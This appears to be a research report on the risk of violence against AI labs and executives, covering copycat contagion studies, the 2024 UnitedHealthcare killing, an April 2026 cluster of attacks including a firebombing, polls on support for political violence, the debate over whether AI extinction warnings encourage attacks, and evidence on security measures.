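### Aircraft hijackings

Hijackings give the clearest evidence of contagion. Holden's 1986 study, summarised by Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, covered attempts in the United States from 1968 to 1972. It separated transport hijackings, where the hijacker wanted to be flown somewhere, from extortion hijackings, where the hijacker wanted money or made other demands. On average, a successful transport hijacking led to 0.75 further attempts of the same type, with a median delay of 60 days, and a successful extortion hijacking led to two, with a median delay of 44 days. These further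 attempts made up 53 per cent of all transport attempts and 85 per cent of all extortion attempts. Failed hijackings had no such effect, and hijackings abroad did not affect the American rate.

Only successful extortion hijackings led to further attempts. If each success led to two attempts, and these made up 85 per cent of the total, only about 42 per cent of extortion attempts can have succeeded. The average attempt therefore led to 0.85 others, too few for the runaway growth that would normally follow if every attempt led to two more.

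Dugan and colleagues used a much longer record of 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003, with detailed data on 828 of them. They modelled the time until the next attempt and found that attempts became more frequent after a run of successful hijackings close together, but not after a run of failures. Their data include Holden's period, so the two studies are not independent. Still, the finding makes sense, since a rash of hijackings for money followed a 1971 case in which a man parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000 and was never found.

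Dugan and colleagues took their definition of success from the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires hijackers to reach their destination without immediate arrest or death. By this standard the firebombing failed, since police arrested the suspect within hours and nobody was hurt. But success depends on what an attacker wants, and Dugan and colleagues point out that the definition would class the attacks of 11 September 2001 as failures. Someone who wants to frighten an industry or get his ideas into the newspapers may regard the firebombing as a success, so the behaviour of hijackers who wanted money or a flight to Cuba is a poor guide to his.

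### Mass killings

Towers and colleagues also fitted their model to 188 American school shootings from 1998 to 2013. They estimated that each triggered 0.22 others, with an average delay of 12.9 days. They found no significant contagion among 373 shootings in which three or more people were shot but at most three died, and suggested that such shootings are too common to attract much attention. But these shootings may be just as contagious as mass killings. The estimate for both was 0.28, with a margin of error from zero to 0.62 for these shootings and from 0.10 to 0.56 for mass killings.

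Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same 232 killings, finding no evidence of contagion in the two weeks after a killing. They compared the clusters of real killings with those in 500 random series of dates, and compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They allowed that copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

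Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*. Part of the earlier test measured the share of killings that fell within 14 days of the previous one. Killings were 12.5 days apart on average, so most would fall within 14 days by chance. A constant rate predicts 69 per cent and the contagion model 71 per cent, a difference too small to detect with 232 events. The contagion model predicts more killings than a constant rate in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and these differences nearly cancel out over two weeks. When Towers and colleagues used the day of each killing instead of a two-week total, the contagion model fitted clearly better. It also fitted better on 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017, which neither side had used to build its model.

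This reply answers the statistical objection well, but it shows only that the rate of killings is not constant. The excess killings in the data fall within a few days of the previous one, and few people go from first thinking of a mass killing to carrying one out that quickly. If contagion does work that fast, it probably leads some people who had already prepared an attack to carry it out sooner. That still matters for a security team, because the days after an attack would be more dangerous even if the yearly total stayed the same.

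### Why the estimates differ

*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) estimates from the data how the increased risk after an attack fades, instead of assuming an exponential curve. It applies this method to four lists of American mass shootings, which contain between 92 and 2,669 events because their compilers defined a mass shooting differently. Diouane and Silver used 200 public mass shootings and separated the 128 in which the attacker died at the scene from the 72 in which he survived.

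| Study | Events | Further attacks per attack | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden, as Dugan and colleagues report it | US hijackings for transport, 1968–1972 | 0.75 per success | Median delay 60 days |
| Holden, as Dugan and colleagues report it | US hijackings for extortion, 1968–1972 | 2 per success | Median delay 44 days |
| Towers and colleagues, 2015 | 232 mass killings, 2006–2013 | 0.28 | Average delay 13 days |
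| Lankford and Tomek | The same 232 mass killings | No evidence of any | Within 14 days |
| Boyd and Molyneux | Four lists of mass shootings, 1999–2020 | 0.46 to 0.90 | 2% to 90% of triggered attacks within two weeks |
| Diouane and Silver | 200 public mass shootings, 1966–2024 | 0.02 to 0.34, depending on whether each attacker survived | Average delay from about 20 hours to 20 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies set the baseline. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant baseline, although one of their lists covered 21 years and two-fifths of its shootings happened in the last five. With a constant baseline, a rising trend can only be explained as contagion. When applied to another list, their model implied that earlier shootings had triggered about 90 per cent of all shootings, which is hard to believe. Towers and colleagues let the baseline follow a running average and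 got a lower figure.

Diouane and Silver's results show the same problem. They estimated that each shooting whose attacker survived triggered 0.34 later shootings in which the attacker died. When they split the data at the year 2000, the estimate was 0.10 for the earlier period and 0.25 for the later one, both lower than the estimate for the whole period. The average delay also fell from 20 days to between two and five. The most likely reason is that the model for the whole period attributed a change in the baseline to contagion. Their own check of the fit also found a shift between the two periods.

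Results also depend on which events are grouped together. King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016. Within one type, such as family killings or public killings, a killing gave no sign that another was imminent, but the pattern changed when they pooled all types. Imitation does not easily explain this, because a public shooting should be more likely to inspire another public attack than to inspire a family killing. However, separating the types leaves smaller groups, in which an effect is harder to detect. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing*, found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect.

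A modest short-term effect fits these results best. Each attack leads to perhaps a few tenths of an additional attack or less, and the effect may only be on the timing of attacks. The models are not designed to detect long-term imitation, so none of the estimates rules it out. Diouane and Silver cite a 2024 study in which nearly 80 per cent of copycat mass shooters attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years.

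### Terrorism and assassination

Researchers have also applied self-exciting models to terrorism. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a version that assigns each country an intrinsic risk, a volatility (how strongly one attack raises the rate) and a resilience (how long the rise lasts). These values differ between countries and can change over time within one, as a study of bombings in Northern Ireland found. In *Dynamics of terrorism* (1983), Hamilton and Hamilton studied international terrorism in 16 countries from 1968 to 1978 and found some evidence that the tendency of attacks to incite more violence was easier to reverse in poorer, less democratic and less educated societies, where governments could more easily use repression.

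These findings apply poorly to AI labs. Many of the attacks studied came from organisations, which can strike several times in a month because they have people, money and weapons ready. A cluster of attacks may therefore be one group's campaign rather than the work of strangers copying each other. The attacks and threats against labs have no known organisation behind them.

Assassinations are closer to the danger facing a chief executive, but there are too few to measure a copycat effect reliably. The Violence Project's *Political Assassinations* lists 29 attacks and attempts on American political figures and officials from 1963 to 2025, about one every two years. With so few events, a model can hardly separate the effect of one attack on the next from changes in the political climate, which would also bunch attacks together. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West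 Point calls assassination understudied and, as a result, poorly understood.

### The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive

On 4 December 2024 a man shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in New York. Miller (2026) reports in Newsweek that the man pleaded guilty on 14 August 2026 to two federal stalking charges and admitted the shooting in court. He faces up to life in prison, and the federal judge is due to sentence him on 18 December.

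On the day of the plea, the Associated Press still expected the state murder trial to begin on 8 September, but three days later the judge postponed it until at least 10 December (Fisher, 2026, in Newsday). At a hearing on that date, the defence will ask the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the state is prosecuting the defendant a second time for the same event. New York has a law against such double prosecutions, but lawyers who spoke to Miller were unsure how the judge would rule.

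The December 2024 killing alarmed companies far beyond health insurance, but nobody has measured its effect on the danger to executives. No public count of threats or attacks appears to use the same definition, companies and method before and after it. The best study of attacks on American public figures, which Amman co-wrote, covers attacks only through 2015.

Security firms say that threats have risen, and they may well be right, since they see messages that nobody else does. But their impressions are weak evidence of a rate, because their client lists probably grew after the killing, their clients became more likely to forward hostile messages, and they earn more when companies are worried. Fortune reported a more specific figure for 2026, a sevenfold increase in threats against AI executives. Without the underlying numbers, that could be a rise from two threats to 14 or from 200 to 1,400,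 which would call for quite different responses.

Even with a proper count of attacks, it would take years to establish whether the rate had risen. Suppose there were four attacks on executives in the two years before the killing and eight in the two years after. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least eight of the twelve attacks would still fall in the later period about 19 per cent of the time.

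Evidence of imitation is easier to find, though there is little of it. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press coverage of violence against the industry, reports that the firebombing suspect had posted about doing to technology executives what had been done to Thompson. If the post is genuine, he had Thompson's killing in mind, which is a closer link than the comparisons strangers later made on TikTok. It doesn't show that the firebombing wouldn't have happened without the killing. His essays were about extinction rather than insurance, and his lawyers say he was psychotic.

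The 16-month gap between the two events fits long-term copying better than short-term contagion. Under the estimate by Towers and colleagues, practically none of the added risk from an attack remains after that long. The absence of another attack in the few weeks after December 2024 was therefore not a good reason for a lab to relax.

The court hearings may matter for the same reason. Diouane and Silver suggest that attackers who survive have more influence because investigations and trials keep them in the news longer. Their estimate is too uncertain to prove this, and it comes from mass shootings. But hearing dates are public, and asking reception staff and whoever reads hostile mail to be alert in those weeks would take little effort.

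### The April 2026 cluster

Four incidents in the AI series occurred in the ten days from 6 to 15 April 2026: the shots at the councillor's home, the firebombing, the shots near the chief executive's home and the visit to Anthropic's lobby. At first sight, this cluster seems very unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose such incidents occur independently at a steady rate of six a year. The average number in ten days would be 6 × 10 ÷ 365, or about 0.16. The probability of exactly k incidents in that time is e^(−0.16) × 0.16ᵏ ÷ k!. Using the unrounded average, the probability of four or more is about 1 in 37,000.

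That figure would be right if somebody had picked 6 to 15 April before the month began, but the window was chosen to fit the incidents. The relevant figure is the chance of finding four or more incidents in at least one ten-day stretch of the year, which is about 1 in 280. Over two years, roughly the period that the series covers, it is about 1 in 140. The ten-day length was also chosen to fit the incidents, and a cluster over eight days or three weeks would have seemed just as striking.

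| Incidents a year | Cluster | Window | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 or more | One ten-day window fixed in advance | 1 in 37,000 |
| 6 | 4 or more | Any ten days in a year | 1 in 280 |
| 12 | 4 or more | Any ten days in a year | 1 in 22 |
| 6 | 3 or more | Any ten days in a year | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 2 or more | Any ten days in a year | 1 in 5 |

The rate of six incidents a year is a guess, and more incidents came to light as attention increased after the firebombing. If twelve a year would come to light at that level of attention, the chance of four in some ten-day window rises to about 1 in 22. Scientific American's *Is the U.S. in a new era of political violence?* similarly says that political attacks feel different from those of earlier periods partly because social media makes them so visible.

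The four incidents also differ in kind. The shots of 12 April were probably not aimed at an AI company. Without them, three incidents remain, and a cluster of three would occur at some point in a year about one time in 16. The councillor did not work for a lab, so two remain if only incidents at a lab or its leaders' homes count. The assumed rate should then fall as well, but even at three a year there would be a one in five chance of two within ten days. A man who said he wanted to warn an executive may not belong in the same category as a firebomber.

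Some of these probabilities are still small enough to suggest that April was unusual. They are evidence against a steady rate of incidents, but not specifically for contagion, because hostility to AI was growing anyway and could have raised the rate. Given the order of events, only the lobby visit could plausibly have been a reaction to the firebombing.

If attacks on labs normally happen once every two years, the chance of one in any fortnight is about 2 per cent. The estimate by Towers and colleagues implies that an attack would add about 0.18 further attacks in the first fortnight afterwards, but those could be aimed at anyone in the country. If one in ten were aimed at an AI lab, the fortnight's risk would roughly double, to 4 per cent. This result combines an estimate that was not made for attacks on labs with a guess about how many would target them. It still supports adding guards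 for a short time and then withdrawing them, because under the same model about 96 per cent of the added risk has passed after six weeks.

### Withholding names and writings

Many researchers and campaigners ask news media not to publish attackers' names, pictures and writings. They argue that publicity rewards attackers and gives later ones somebody to admire.

The evidence on publicity is divided. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, describes the two main studies. In one, Michael Jetter and Jay Walker counted segments about shootings on ABC's evening news. More coverage predicted more mass shootings for up to a month, but a wave of shootings could explain both the coverage and the later shootings. They therefore looked at times when a natural disaster had pushed shootings off the programme. Fewer shootings seemed to follow, which suggests that coverage itself had an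 effect. The method assumes that disasters affect shootings only by displacing news, but a hurricane may also reduce shootings by keeping people at home.

James Alan Fox and four co-authors measured coverage more broadly, in over a dozen newspapers, several television programmes and the Associated Press wire. They studied only mass public shootings, the type that gets national attention. Coverage jumped after each shooting, especially in the first three days, but the jumps did not lead to more shootings. Their sample was smaller, so they could have missed a weak effect.

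Both studies measured the amount of coverage, not whether it named the attacker, so neither tested the guidance itself. Individual cases provide a better argument for withholding names. The Trace notes that the man who killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 took inspiration from the attacks at Columbine and Virginia Tech. The attacker in a racist shooting in Buffalo in 2022 had also drawn on earlier killers, and the FBI warned afterward that his widely shared writings could inspire others.

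The gaps of several years between copycat attacks and the attacks they imitate suggest that what stays online matters more than the first day's headlines. However, few of the attackers the Secret Service studied seem to have wanted fame, so many may not care whether their names are published. Publicity can also help catch attackers, as it did with the Unabomber, so publishing details that might identify an attacker who is still at large can be worth the risk of inspiring copycats.

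A lab cannot control the newspapers or the court files, but it can leave a suspect's name out of its own statements, and it loses nothing by doing so once police have made an arrest. A good first statement would say that someone attacked an office, whether anyone was hurt, whether police have a suspect and whether staff should come to work. It would leave out the suspect's name and picture, the method, the contents of anything the suspect wrote, and photographs of the damage. Employees who may be on a list of targets need to know more than the public, and the company should tell them privately.

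If successful attacks are the ones that spread, as the hijacking studies suggest, a lab has a further reason to keep to the facts and not make an attack sound more effective than it was. It may be tempted to exaggerate because a frightening account wins sympathy. When nobody was hurt and police arrested the attacker within two hours, the lab's statement should say so without taunting him. The lab should also avoid announcing a motive before there is evidence for it. Confidently claiming that he acted for a cause makes him a martyr for it, and the claim may be wrong if he was ill.

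Corrections are also useful. OpenAI's statement that the shots fired on 12 April were unrelated to its chief executive countered the impression of a growing wave of attacks. The chief executive also published a family photograph in the hope of dissuading the next attacker. No study here tests whether such a picture deters anyone, and it drew more attention to the attack and to a child, so a security team should not count it as protection.

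## Opinion surveys and the dispute over warnings about AI

A week after a gunman killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, pollsters were asking Americans whether they approved, and some of the answers were alarming. After the firebombing of April 2026, people in and around the AI industry began a related argument over whether those who warn that AI could wipe out humanity share the blame for violence. Polls do little to settle that argument. Experiments on violent language are more helpful, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether warnings about AI make people more willing to accept violence.

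### Approval of attacks on executives

Emerson College surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 11 to 13 December 2024. It asked whether "the actions of the killer of the United Healthcare CEO" were acceptable, according to NewsBusters' *UnitedHealth CEO's Murder Was 'Acceptable,' 41% of Young Voters* (2024). Emerson College Polling's *Majority Think Tariffs Will Hurt US Economy* reports that 17 per cent of respondents found the actions acceptable, 68 per cent found them unacceptable and 16 per cent were unsure. Among voters aged 18 to 29, 41 per cent found them acceptable and 40 per cent found them unacceptable.

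The figure for young voters comes from a small group. If 150 of the 1,000 were under 30, the margin of error would be about eight points either way. The question also didn't define "acceptable", so someone furious with health insurers could choose it to express that anger without wanting another executive dead.

In April 2025, the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies how extreme ideas spread online, and a Rutgers University laboratory published a survey of 1,264 adults. It asked whether murdering Donald Trump or Elon Musk would be justified. The Christian Post reports that 31.6 per cent thought murdering Musk would be at least somewhat justified. For Trump the figure was 38.5 per cent, according to Issues & Insights' *Who's To Blame For The Left's 'Assassination Culture'?* (2025). The Blaze reports that just over 4 per cent chose the strongest answer, "completely justified",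 for Musk and nearly 6 per cent chose it for Trump.

Musk is the only leader of an AI company in either survey, but in April 2025 he was in the news mainly for cutting the federal government, so the result is weak evidence of how people would answer a question about the head of an AI lab. It is also unclear how representative the sample was. NCRI's researchers, writing in City Journal, call their surveys nationally representative, while Fox News describes the report as "nonprobability-based", meaning that the researchers did not draw respondents at random from the population. These descriptions can both be true if the researchers matched a panel of volunteers to the population by age, sex and other traits, but the result would then be accurate only if the volunteers' views were similar to everyone else's.

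Approval of violence is also a poor guide to who attacks. The Daily Wire's *Women Are More Likely To Support Political Assassinations* reports that finding from a later NCRI poll, but nearly all the lone-actor terrorists in the studies of past attackers were men.

### How careless questions inflate support

In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) tested how much survey estimates of that support depend on the question asked. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier surveys, according to Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*.

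One cause was the answer scale. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that earlier surveys had no "don't know" option, so people with little interest in politics picked an answer arbitrarily. Four of the five choices counted as accepting violence, so a random answer counted as support 80 per cent of the time. If 2.9 per cent of attentive people support violence and a fifth of the sample answers at random, the survey would report 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 80, or about 18.3 per cent. Random answers at that rate could explain almost the whole gap. They may have been less common, because Westwood and colleagues also blame questions about violence in general, which leave respondents to imagine the act.

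Emerson's poll let people say they were unsure. If it offered two answers calling the killing acceptable, two calling it unacceptable, and "unsure", random clicking would produce a split of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Young voters split 41, 40 and 19. Many of them surely meant what they said, but a good share may not have. The result for all voters does not resemble random clicking, so some approval of the killing was real.

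The political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose work Westwood and colleagues had criticised, objected that the critique played down the role of politics. They write that both teams' tests show violent views varying with the partisan context, so such views reflect more than a generally aggressive temperament. That can be true even if overall support for violence is low. For a lab, it means that a small amount of real support could grow or shrink with the political dispute over AI.

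Later surveys support the lower estimates. Westwood's own group found about 1 per cent support for partisan murder in the week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025). In the same month Kennedy, in *Support for Violence in the U.S*, asked 502 people two questions from the polling company YouGov and had an AI interviewer ask them to elaborate. Judging by their fuller answers, far fewer people endorsed violence than recent polls had suggested, as Ohio State's IDEA reports in *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025).

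The difference that wording makes is visible even within one questionnaire. YouGov surveyed 1,115 adult citizens from 27 to 30 April 2026, and YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) lists the questions and answers:

| Question (paraphrased) | Yes |
|---|---|
| Is physical violence ever justified to protect the country from radical extremists? | 19% |
| Is violence ever justified to hold the government or politicians accountable? | 13% |
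| Is assassinating officials ever justified to protect the country from radical extremists? | 11% |
| Would you ever personally resort to violence to hold them accountable? | 5% |
| Is it appropriate to threaten violence against political opponents? | 4% |

It would be odd to approve of killing an official but not of threatening one, so some of the 11 per cent probably had a tyrant in mind or read the question too quickly. The 5 per cent who said they might use violence themselves would amount to about 12 million people. If even one in a thousand of them acted each year, the country would have 12,000 such attacks annually.

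These surveys may still be useful for tracking change. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans' views on political violence* (2026) reports that, among more than 8,000 adults, support for political violence and willingness to take part in it stayed largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a period that includes the UnitedHealthcare killing. If the killing made Americans in general much more tolerant of violence, this survey did not detect it, though its questions about politics could have missed a change in attitudes only toward violence against executives. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* cautions that people who support violence will not necessarily commit it, but adds that attitudes and behaviour are linked.

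Inflated figures on support for violence can do harm. Americans tend to overestimate their opponents' support for violence, according to More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States*. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that people became less supportive of violence themselves when they learned that their opponents supported it less than they had thought. Repeating that two in five young people approve of killing executives might therefore increase support for violence. Fear of violence can also do harm. In the Polarization Research Lab's survey, 31 per cent said they would avoid political expression for fear of violence, and 49 per cent would trade civil liberties for protection from it.

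### Polls about AI

No published poll appears to have asked about violence against the people who build AI, although pollsters in 2026 asked about violence and about AI separately. YouGov's April survey began less than three weeks after the firebombing, but its questions on violence were about government, political opponents and a shooting outside a dinner that Trump attended.

Polls on AI measure worry and dislike, both of which are widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans held that view in October 2026. In a September poll, about two-thirds of respondents said there was a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development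 but not stop it. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 per cent in a year.

These numbers don't measure the danger to lab staff. Two-thirds of American adults is about 180 million people, but prosecutors have accused one man of attacking a lab out of fear of human extinction.

### Experiments on violent and alarming language

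In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political advertisements that differed only in whether they used mildly violent language, such as talk of fighting. The violent wording raised support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities, particularly younger adults. An average over the whole audience can therefore hide an effect on the few people a security team is most concerned about.

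The experiment is only indirect evidence about warnings that AI could cause extinction, because such warnings usually contain no violent language. If they do encourage violence, they probably do so in a different way. A person who believes that everyone will soon die, and that nobody in power will prevent it, may come to see an attack as self-defence. Threat assessors look for a similar belief, that violence is necessary and cannot wait, under the "last resort" item of the TRAP-18. A warning that time is short could contribute the urgency, but the conviction that nothing except violence will work must have another source.

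*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows one way to study warnings directly. In March 2026, researchers gave people the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both, the median estimate after the talk was a 70 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. The questionnaire covered beliefs and priorities but not violence. The study also had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to resemble the public. But the method would be easy to extend.

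There is some evidence that lonely young men might be more vulnerable. Gallup found that 45 per cent of men aged 18 to 29 who always or often felt lonely said political violence was sometimes acceptable, compared with 33 per cent of those who sometimes felt lonely and 25 per cent of often-lonely women of the same age. The question is as vague as those Westwood and colleagues criticise, so the differences between groups are more useful than the percentages themselves. Lonely young men may also spend more time online, where they would see both warnings about AI and jokes about killing executives. The poll does not show which of these matters, if either does.

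Researchers who study online extremism have found it easier to trace what happens after an attack than to show whether online rhetoric caused it. A Just Security analysis of material from March to September 2025 shows how extremists turned violent incidents into propaganda, but it does not settle the long debate over whether such rhetoric causes violence. After the April firebombing, The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, found a limited but notable number of supportive messages, far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing. These messages praised an actual attack, which makes them a more plausible danger than a warning with no call to violence, and the experiments give no reason to treat the two alike.

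### Who is to blame for April 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that soon after the firebombing, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. According to NonZero Newsletter, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of alarm about AI, read the suspect's posts and described "a long radicalization process" shaped by rhetoric about existential risk. She told Dawn that society needed to discuss how talk of extinction "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that "the rhetoric of the pause/stop crowd is out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence.

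Weiss-Blatt's claim is the more careful of the two, because it allows that most listeners are unaffected. The suspect's essays give it some support by showing what he feared, but they cannot show what he would have done without the warnings, and his lawyers say he was psychotic. Even if she is right, the remedy is unclear, because a warning to the public also reaches its most vulnerable members.

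Another critic, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, argued that the movement has "a structural incentive to commit political violence", according to Aventine. The reasoning is that someone who truly believes AI will kill everyone should be willing to do anything to stop it. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk who had warned lab security teams about the missing Stop AI co-founder, answers that violence would not stop AI, and that it would discredit the movement, give governments a reason to suppress dissent, and make public oversight and international cooperation harder. The essay adds that telling people such beliefs inevitably lead to violence makes violence more likely.

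This is a good answer for anyone weighing consequences, and a simpler moral answer is that it is wrong to try to kill people for their work. Neither will reach a person who is too ill or desperate to weigh anything. The essay also concedes an awkward comparison with people who bombed abortion clinics. They thought they were preventing murder, but most people who shared their view of abortion never hurt anybody. A belief that lives are at stake can therefore be part of an attacker's reasoning even though almost everyone else who holds it does no harm.

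The campaign groups condemned the attack. PauseAI said it condemned "all forms of violence" and that the suspect had no formal role in the group, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. Stop AI's moderators had told the suspect that discussing violence would get him banned, and one of the group's co-founders said that "violence will not help" and urged people to take non-violent action. The groups differ over what counts as non-violent action. *You can't trust violence* describes PauseAI as rejecting all illegal activity, while Stop AI blocks doorways but counts damage to property as violence. Both groups have an obvious interest in condemning violence, but Stop AI's conduct supports its statement, since it had reported a former member to the police months earlier.

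jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that most prominent people in AI safety condemned the crime, including some of the harshest critics of OpenAI's chief executive, while reactions on Instagram were different. If applause for an attack is the danger, the place to look for it is outside the AI safety groups that are being blamed.

### The labs' own warnings

On the day of the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He had in mind a critical New Yorker article about himself as well as the wider debate, and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives". A few days later, according to Fortune, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained about two extremes. He said one group promises a life of leisure and the "doomers" have a very dark view of humanity.

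Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that the heads of AI companies had inflamed the debate themselves, and that Altman's call for calm was unconvincing after he had spent a decade warning about AI's dangers. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, stressed that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked.

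The labs issue the same warnings as campaigners, and a chief executive's words reach further than a post on a chat server, so it is hard to blame campaigners alone for violence the warnings may inspire. This does not make the warnings safe. The risk that they will drive some people to violence is a reason to improve them if they are true and to stop them if they are false. People who put the risk of extinction near zero therefore see only the harm the warnings do, while those who put it at 10 per cent see silence as the greater danger.

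In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In September a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported that the accusation drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. The current leader of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that in the next decade above 10 per cent. Other safety researchers at the company broadly backed the former researcher's account.

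Within two days, senators from both parties called for action. Lichtenberg points out that earlier warnings like it had reached far fewer people. A resignation post from an OpenAI safety leader in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and one from an Anthropic researcher in February 2026 drew about a million. He suggests that a public already angry about data centres was readier to listen, and that beliefs can also spread through repetition alone. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence that the warning is correct.

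### Blocked democratic routes

Platformer's columnist also argued that people who believe they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. He accused OpenAI of closing that route by lobbying against a California safety bill and parts of the European Union's AI Act, and for an Illinois bill that would limit its liability. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence from the Combating Terrorism Center, likewise lists state and institutional power as one of three sources of grievance that could lead to attacks, along with the economic order and people's social and personal lives. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem, which could further close off lawful debate.

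The argument is plausible, but the cases fit it unevenly. Opponents of data centres had many lawful successes. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Yet someone shot at the Indianapolis councillor's front door on 6 April. Whoever did it may have cared only about the project they had failed to stop, in which case successes elsewhere would have mattered little to them. In the firebombing case, the suspect's lawyer says his client had advocated peaceful measures, but there is no public evidence that a particular political defeat changed his mind.

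Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* proposes calmer language instead. It argues that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise would not, and notes that the Unabomber justified his bombings as a way to avert disaster. Calmer language is compatible with keeping political routes open. A speaker can state a frightening probability, explain what a bill would do about it, and say plainly that attacking people is wrong. The speaker gives up very little by doing this, even if it has no effect on violence.

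### Evidence that would separate the views

A randomised experiment could test whether warnings raise approval of violence, though not whether they lead to violence. One group would read a warning about extinction, another the same warning with a lawful way to act on it, and a third an unrelated text. Researchers would then describe a specific attack on an AI company and ask what should happen to the attacker, with a "don't know" option. If approval in the third group were 3 per cent, each group would need about 5,300 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 4 per cent. If Weiss-Blatt is right, any rise would be concentrated among lonely, distressed or aggressive people, so researchers would need to recruit many of them and provide support for anyone the warning upset.

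No attack on a lab has become public in the about twelve weeks since the September warning, but that is weak evidence about the warning's effect on behaviour. If attacks normally occur once every two years, the chance of none in twelve weeks is about 89 per cent. If the warning had tripled the rate, the chance would still be 71 per cent.

Threats are common enough to be more informative. A lab that usually logs 20 a month would notice if the number doubled. Labs could count threats in the weeks before and after the resignation, using the same definition throughout, and record what the senders were angry about. If warnings create danger, the total should rise. If they mostly give people who were already dangerous something new to talk about, mentions of extinction should rise while the total stays about the same. News coverage would complicate the comparison, because the companies received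 a lot of attention of all kinds that same week.

Researchers could test the argument about blocked routes by checking whether local officials received more threats after data centre decisions where opponents had no hearing than where they had one and lost. This may be the easiest of the tests to carry out, because councils keep records of hearings and police keep records of threats.

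## Evidence on protective measures and how much is proportionate

Labs have to decide what security to put in place long before anyone settles whether warnings about AI encourage violence. Researchers have evaluated few protective measures well, and most of the useful evidence comes from airport security and ordinary crime. Barriers usually reduce the attacks they target, but some attackers switch to another method or victim.

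### Airport metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, after years of frequent hijackings. William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with extra security for US embassies, the Reagan administration's terrorism laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful of the four policies. Part of the drop in hijackings may be due to a February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination of hijackers, to prosecute or return them.

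*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988 to study what terrorists did instead of hijacking planes after airports installed metal detectors. Its statistical model relates the number of attacks of each type to recent numbers of the other types, so it can show whether one type rises when another falls. The paper found that hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after the detectors were installed, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Enders estimated that other complicated attacks replaced hijackings about one for one.

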